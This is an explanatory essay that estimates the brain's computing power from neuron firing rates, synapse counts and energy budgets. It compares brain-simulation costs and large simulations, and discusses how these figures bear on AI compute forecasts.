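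Many of the higher rates are maximum firing rates, not averages. Kurzweil's 2005 estimate starts from a "reset time" of five milliseconds, which allows 200 signals per second (200 Hz). The calculation therefore assumes that every neuron fires again as soon as it has recovered, although many cells cannot reach 200 Hz.

Recordings from busy cells, which can briefly reach 100 Hz, can lead to the same mistake. Lennie calculated that energy use would be 79 times higher than normal if every cortical neuron averaged 100 Hz.

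### How Carlsmith chose 0.1 to 1 Hz

The experts Carlsmith consulted tended to use higher rates than he did, usually 1 to 10 Hz. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador used 1 Hz, and Konrad Kording suggested roughly 10 Hz. Carlsmith gave more weight to energy budgets and noted that electrode recordings are biased toward active cells. He considered AI Impacts' range of 0.1 to 2 Hz reasonable but lowered the top to 1 Hz, partly because he was rounding to powers of ten and partly because Lennie had treated 0.94 Hz as an overestimate.

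Multiplying 0.1 to 1 Hz by 10^14 to 10^15 synapses gives 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events a second. Carlsmith then estimated the arithmetic each event would need. In the simplest model, each spike takes one addition, which changes the receiving cell's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. In a more detailed model, the channels at the synapse open and close over about 20 milliseconds, and Sarpeshkar allowed 40 operations for this. Carlsmith used a range of 1 to 100 operations per event, to leave room for details he might have missed. This gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

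The top of that range is 10,000 times the bottom. The firing rate contributes a factor of 10, the number of synapses another 10, and the operations per event 100. Knowing the firing rate exactly would still leave a thousandfold range.

Carlsmith's reason for stopping at 1 Hz is weaker than it was in 2020. Lennie's 0.94 Hz is an overestimate only if his division of the cortex's energy is about right, and the chemical measurements that put spikes' share at 70% or more would allow slightly over 1 Hz. The low end also looks less likely. Carlsmith wrote that an average of 10 Hz would require Lennie to be wrong by a factor of 10 to 100, and none of the later energy budgets for the human cortex implies an error close to that size.

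### Why the weighting matters

The gap between the per-neuron and synapse-weighted averages follows from a standard formula. If a neuron fires at rate *r* and makes *s* synapses, the average of *r* × *s* over all neurons is

mean of (*r* × *s*) = (mean *r*) × (mean *s*) + covariance of *r* and *s*

The covariance is the average of (*r* − mean *r*) × (*s* − mean *s*). It is positive if fast neurons tend to make more synapses than slow ones, and negative if they make fewer. Dividing both sides by the mean number of synapses gives

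synapse-weighted average = per-neuron average + covariance ÷ (mean *s*)

In the cortex, the last term is probably negative. Interneurons are about a fifth of cortical neurons, but Howarth and colleagues put inhibitory synapses at only about a tenth of the total in rats. If the same holds in humans, an average interneuron makes about half as many synapses as an average cortical neuron. Suppose that excitatory cells fire at 0.7 Hz and interneurons at 2 Hz, the rate Peyrache and colleagues found in sleeping patients. The two averages are then:

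per-neuron: 0.80 × 0.7 + 0.20 × 2 = 0.96 Hz

synapse-weighted: 0.90 × 0.7 + 0.10 × 2 = 0.83 Hz

The difference is larger at the rates Kiritani and colleagues measured in awake mice, where the per-neuron average is 4.9 Hz and the synapse-weighted average is 3.3 Hz. Parvalbumin cells would produce 56% of the spikes and, if they make half of the inhibitory synapses, about 41% of the synaptic events. A low firing rate for these fast-spiking cells in humans would therefore lower the total number of synaptic events considerably.

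### Synaptic events by type of cell

The same method can be applied to the whole brain, although the number of synapses each type makes is uncertain outside the cortex. This number matters most for granule cells. If 22 million Purkinje cells each receive 200,000 parallel fibre synapses, the average granule cell makes about 64 of them, plus an unknown number onto interneurons. Martins and colleagues' total for the cerebellum would give about 475 synapses per neuron. The table uses 200 per granule cell. The synapse counts for Purkinje cells, cerebellar interneurons and the rest of the brain are rough assumptions. The firing rates are the middle values from the whole-brain calculation, with the cortex divided into three types of cell.

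| Class | Neurons | Synapses made by each | Rate | Synaptic events per second | Share of events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortical excitatory cells | 13.1 billion | 11,000 | 0.7 Hz | 1.0 × 10^14 | 61% |
| Cortical fast-spiking cells | 0.8 billion | 5,000 | 5 Hz | 2.0 × 10^13 | 12% |
| Other cortical interneurons | 2.5 billion | 5,000 | 1 Hz | 1.3 × 10^13 | 8% |
| Granule cells | 69 billion | 200 | 0.5 Hz | 6.9 × 10^12 | 4% |
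| Purkinje cells | 22 million | 1,000 | 80 Hz | 1.8 × 10^12 | 1% |
| Cerebellar interneurons | 0.5 billion | 500 | 20 Hz | 5.0 × 10^12 | 3% |
| Rest of the brain | 0.69 billion | 5,000 | 5 Hz | 1.7 × 10^13 | 10% |

The total is about 1.6 × 10^14 synaptic events a second, and cortical neurons produce four fifths of them. Granule cells make up 80% of the brain's neurons and produce about half of its spikes, but only 4% of the events. Purkinje cells fire more than 100 times as fast as cortical excitatory cells, but are so few that they produce about 1% of the events.

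In this example the synapse-weighted average is 0.92 Hz and the per-neuron average is 0.76 Hz. The two are close only because granule cells and cortical cells happen to have similar rates. Changing the granule cell rate separates them:

| Granule cell rate | Per-neuron average | Synapse-weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 Hz | 0.44 Hz | 0.89 Hz |
| 0.5 Hz | 0.76 Hz | 0.92 Hz |
| 2 Hz | 2.0 Hz | 1.04 Hz |
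| 5 Hz | 4.4 Hz | 1.27 Hz |

The per-neuron average rises tenfold from the first row to the last, while the synapse-weighted average rises by less than 50%. The largest uncertainty in the brain's average firing rate therefore has little effect on estimates of its computing power.

Differences among cells in the cortex could have a greater effect. In the lognormal example with a *σ* of 1.5, the busiest tenth of pyramidal cells produces 59% of the spikes. If those cells also made twice as many synapses as the average pyramidal cell, pyramidal cells would produce 54% more synaptic events than the table shows. If the busiest cells made fewer synapses than average, the total would be lower.

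Axons from the thalamus are another uncertainty, because the table assigns all cortical synapses to cortical neurons. If 5% of these synapses belonged to thalamic cells firing at 10 Hz, the whole-brain total would rise by almost half. Thalamic relay cells, though far fewer, could then affect the total more than fast-spiking interneurons do.

### Energy limits synapses and firing rate together

Lennie's figures for the human neocortex imply 3.3 × 10^14 synapses. At a firing rate of 0.16 Hz, they would receive about 5 × 10^13 synaptic events a second.

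The product of synapse number and average firing rate is more reliable than either number alone. Most of the energy a spike uses goes to its effects at synapses, so if neurons make more synapses, each spike uses more energy and the cortex's energy supply can support fewer spikes. Carlsmith suggested in a footnote that energy use might rule out some combinations of synapse number and firing rate, but did not calculate which.

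The calculation uses Lennie's budget with the lower estimate for the energy used along axons. A spike takes about 0.3 billion ATP to travel through the neuron and an average of about 85,000 ATP for each synapse it reaches, including synapses that release no transmitter. The next table keeps Lennie's energy supply of 3.0 billion ATP per neuron per second and varies the number of synapses. It includes both his estimate that 13% of the energy goes to spikes and the 70% that later measurements support.

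| Cortical synapses | Rate if spikes use 13% | Events per second | Rate if spikes use 70% | Events per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 × 10^14 | 0.38 Hz | 6.2 × 10^13 | 2.0 Hz | 3.3 × 10^14 |
| 3.3 × 10^14 | 0.22 Hz | 7.2 × 10^13 | 1.2 Hz | 3.9 × 10^14 |
| 6.7 × 10^14 | 0.12 Hz | 7.9 × 10^13 | 0.64 Hz | 4.3 × 10^14 |

Between the first row and the last, the number of synapses rises fourfold and the sustainable firing rate falls by more than two thirds, but the number of events changes by less than a third. Multiplying the highest plausible synapse count by the highest plausible firing rate therefore overstates the upper limit. The calculation in the table assumes that axon length doesn't depend on the number of synapses. If axons with more synapses were also longer, the number of events would vary even less.

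The total of 1.3 × 10^14 for cortical neurons in the table of cell types lies between the two energy-based estimates. Those estimates differ fivefold entirely because of the dispute over how much energy spikes use.

At the same energy per event, the top of Carlsmith's range, 10^15 events a second, would use about 80% of the brain's energy, which is only just compatible with the highest published estimates of the share used by spikes. Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 would need 16 times the brain's energy supply, and Bostrom's 5 × 10^16 would need 40 times.

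Merkle used a similar check in 1989. According to Martins and colleagues, he divided the brain's power by the energy of a basic operation and found that a 10-watt brain could perform at most 2 × 10^15 synaptic operations a second, a fifth of what he got by multiplying the number of synapses by a rate. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) describes a calculation by the physicist Karlheinz Meier in which 100 billion spikes a second, at 10^−10 joules each, use 10 of the brain's 20 watts. That is about one spike per neuron per second, and it leaves 10 watts for the synapses and everything else.

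Across cell types too, energy use is probably more closely proportional to the number of synaptic events than to the number of spikes. In rats, a granule cell spike uses about a fortieth as much energy as a cortical spike. But if a granule cell makes about 200 synapses, the 11 million ATP molecules it uses per spike come to 55,000 per synaptic event, the same order of magnitude as in the human cortex.

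### When the firing rate stops mattering

All of these estimates assume that a computer does no work for a synapse until a spike arrives, an approach called event-driven simulation. In a clock-driven simulation, the computer instead updates every part of the model at fixed intervals, often every millisecond, whether or not anything has happened there. Many simulations combine the two. Carlsmith gives the example of a 2009 brain model by Ananthanarayanan and colleagues, which updated neurons at every step but synapses only when a spike arrived. The cost of such a model is

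operations per second = (neurons × steps per second × operations per step) + (synapses × firing rate × operations per event)

Only the second part depends on the firing rate. Eugene Izhikevich estimated in 2004 that simulating a simple "integrate-and-fire" neuron, which adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, takes about 5 to 13 operations per millisecond. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which also includes sodium and potassium channels, takes about 1,200. The table applies these figures to 86 billion neurons and 2 × 10^14 synapses.

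| Type of simulation | FLOP/s at 0.2 Hz | At 1 Hz | At 10 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neurons (5 operations a step), 1 operation per event | 4.7 × 10^14 | 6.3 × 10^14 | 2.4 × 10^15 |
| Simple neurons, 100 operations per event | 4.4 × 10^15 | 2.0 × 10^16 | 2.0 × 10^17 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, 1 operation per event | 1.03 × 10^17 | 1.03 × 10^17 | 1.05 × 10^17 |
| Every synapse updated each millisecond, 1 operation each | 2.0 × 10^17 | 2.0 × 10^17 | 2.0 × 10^17 |

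In the first row, cutting the rate from 1 to 0.2 Hz reduces the number of operations by only a quarter, because most of them go to updating the neurons. In the second row, the same cut reduces the number by almost four fifths. In the last two rows, it makes almost no difference. How much the firing rate matters therefore depends on whether most operations happen at synapses, and whether they happen only when spikes arrive.

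A programmer could also update neurons only when they receive input, but this would save little computation in the cortex. At an average firing rate of 0.83 Hz, a cortical neuron with 10,000 synapses receives about 8,300 synaptic events a second, or eight every millisecond, so almost every one-millisecond step would require an update. Granule cells receive only about 84 events a second at rest, so more than 90% of their one-millisecond steps would bring no input. Because granule cells are so numerous, skipping those steps would reduce the computation needed to update the brain's neurons by about three quarters.

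A simulation may need to update synapses and dendrites continuously, because the channels at a synapse stay open for some time after a spike, the strength of a synapse can drift between spikes, and a detailed model of a dendrite has to track voltage along its whole length. Carlsmith assumed that synapses need no computation between spikes when their strength is not changing. If that is wrong, updating 10^14 to 10^15 synapses a thousand times a second would take 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, each of which might take several operations.

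Simulating dendrites in detail would take even more operations. Martins and colleagues list an estimate by the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg that assumes 10^11 neurons with 10^4 compartments each, where a compartment is a short piece of the cell with its own voltage. At 1,200 operations per compartment per millisecond, that comes to 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, whether or not the cells fire. The published total of 1.2 × 10^18 appears to be for one millisecond instead of one second.

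The 100 to 200 Hz in some older estimates would make more sense as an update rate than as a firing rate. Dix, for example, called his 100 Hz a "cycle time". A simulation in steps of 5 to 10 milliseconds would update each synapse 100 to 200 times a second even if the neurons rarely fired.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates the potential saving from event-driven methods at about two orders of magnitude, but notes that they are still uncommon and help less when neurons fire often. Detailed models remain slow. According to *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a biophysically detailed model of one area of rat cortex takes about six days on clusters with 120 processors to simulate ten minutes of activity, which is more than 800 times slower than the real tissue.

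### The largest brain simulations

Researchers can now simulate as many neurons as a human brain contains, though with much simpler cells. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a model with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. They used integrate-and-fire neurons, kept the strength of each synapse fixed, and based the connections between regions on brain scans. The program processed only the synapses that spikes had activated. The paper gives no average firing rate.

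| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Average firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CerebroSim*, human brain (2026) | 86 billion | 100 trillion | – |
| Digital human brain (2022) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 7 Hz |
| Golosio and colleagues, test network (2025) | 0.23 billion | 2.6 trillion | About 8 Hz |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku (2025) | 9 million | 26 billion | – |

The second row comes from *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), which describes a run on 14,012 graphics processors. The third comes from *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025), in which Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues used up to 1,024 graphics processors. They estimated that their method could reach 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on JUPITER, a European supercomputer, but did not run a network of that size. The University of Electro-Communications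 in Tokyo announced the mouse model in November 2025 (UEC, 2025). It has far fewer neurons but simulates each in much more detail.

The known rates of 7 and 8 Hz are several times higher than the human average is likely to be, but running time rises less than proportionally with firing rate. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), which covers the same 86-billion-neuron model, reports that one second of brain activity took 65 seconds to simulate at 7 Hz, 78.8 seconds at 15 Hz and 118.8 seconds at 30 Hz. The time less than doubled while the firing rate rose more than fourfold. Extending the trend down to zero suggests that the simulation would still take about 50 seconds if no neuron fired. Lowering the rate from 7 Hz to 1 Hz would therefore save roughly a fifth of the time.

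The computer's speed does not measure the brain's computing power either, because a simulation can run faster or slower than real time. Feng and colleagues' program sustained 24.44 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which happens to be close to some estimates for the brain. The mouse simulation reached an estimated 7.31 × 10^15 FLOP/s with about a ten-thousandth as many neurons, mainly because its neurons were more complex.

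*CerebroSim* used about 1% of its processors' theoretical capacity of about 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, so arithmetic did not limit it. Fetching synapses from memory and sending spikes between processors took up much of the effort. To save memory, the program could regenerate synapses from random numbers whenever a spike arrived instead of storing them all. In a smaller test, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of the original.

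Uneven firing rates make communication between processors harder in a brain simulation, even when the average rate is low. Feng and colleagues note that some brain regions fire much more often and have denser connections than others, so the processors that simulate them become bottlenecks. In their whole-brain simulation, the largest spike message was about 150 times the average size. Estimates in FLOP/s leave out this communication, and Carlsmith warned that memory and communication can matter as much as arithmetic.

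### What a tenfold change does to a forecast

Carlsmith wrote his estimate for Open Philanthropy, a funder that wanted to know when AI might match human abilities. His colleague Ajeya Cotra used it as one input to a forecast of when companies could afford to train such systems. In such a forecast, a tenfold change in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the date by as long as available computing power takes to grow tenfold.

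When computing power doubled every 18 months, a tenfold increase took about five years, and replacing Kurzweil's 200 Hz with 1 Hz would have moved a forecast by more than 11 years. Olin-Ammentorp cites a four- to fivefold annual increase in the computing used to train leading language models. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes 1.4 to 1.7 years, and a two-hundredfold increase takes less than four years.

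The effect could be larger if bigger models also need more training data. If data grows in proportion to model size, ten times as many operations per second would mean a hundred times as much computing for training, and the forecast would move by about three years. It would move by less if the forecaster also gave weight to methods not based on the brain.

Training runs have also passed some of the thresholds that brain-based forecasts might use. Olin-Ammentorp puts the training of a leading language model in 2025 at about 10^25 operations. A brain that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 320 years to do that many. It would take about 3,200 years at 10^14 operations a second, and still 32 years at 10^16. This comparison doesn't show whether the two kinds of operation are equally useful.

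Brain-based figures probably carry less weight in forecasts of AI timelines than they did in 2020, because researchers can now test directly what AI systems do at a given level of computing power. The figures are still used as units of comparison. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses Carlsmith's preferred 10^15 FLOP/s as a benchmark for estimating how many human-like minds computers could run. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), which compares the computing power of civilisations, uses 10^16 FLOP/s and treats its counts of "brain-equivalents" as accurate only to within a factor of ten.

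The firing rate matters more for estimates of how many brain-equivalents computers can run than for forecasts of dates. If most of the arithmetic happens when spikes arrive, a tenfold lower firing rate cuts the operations a brain needs per second about tenfold. An estimate of 10^15 rather than 10^16 FLOP/s means the same computers can run ten times as many brain-equivalents, but it would change the date in a forecast based on training by a year or two.
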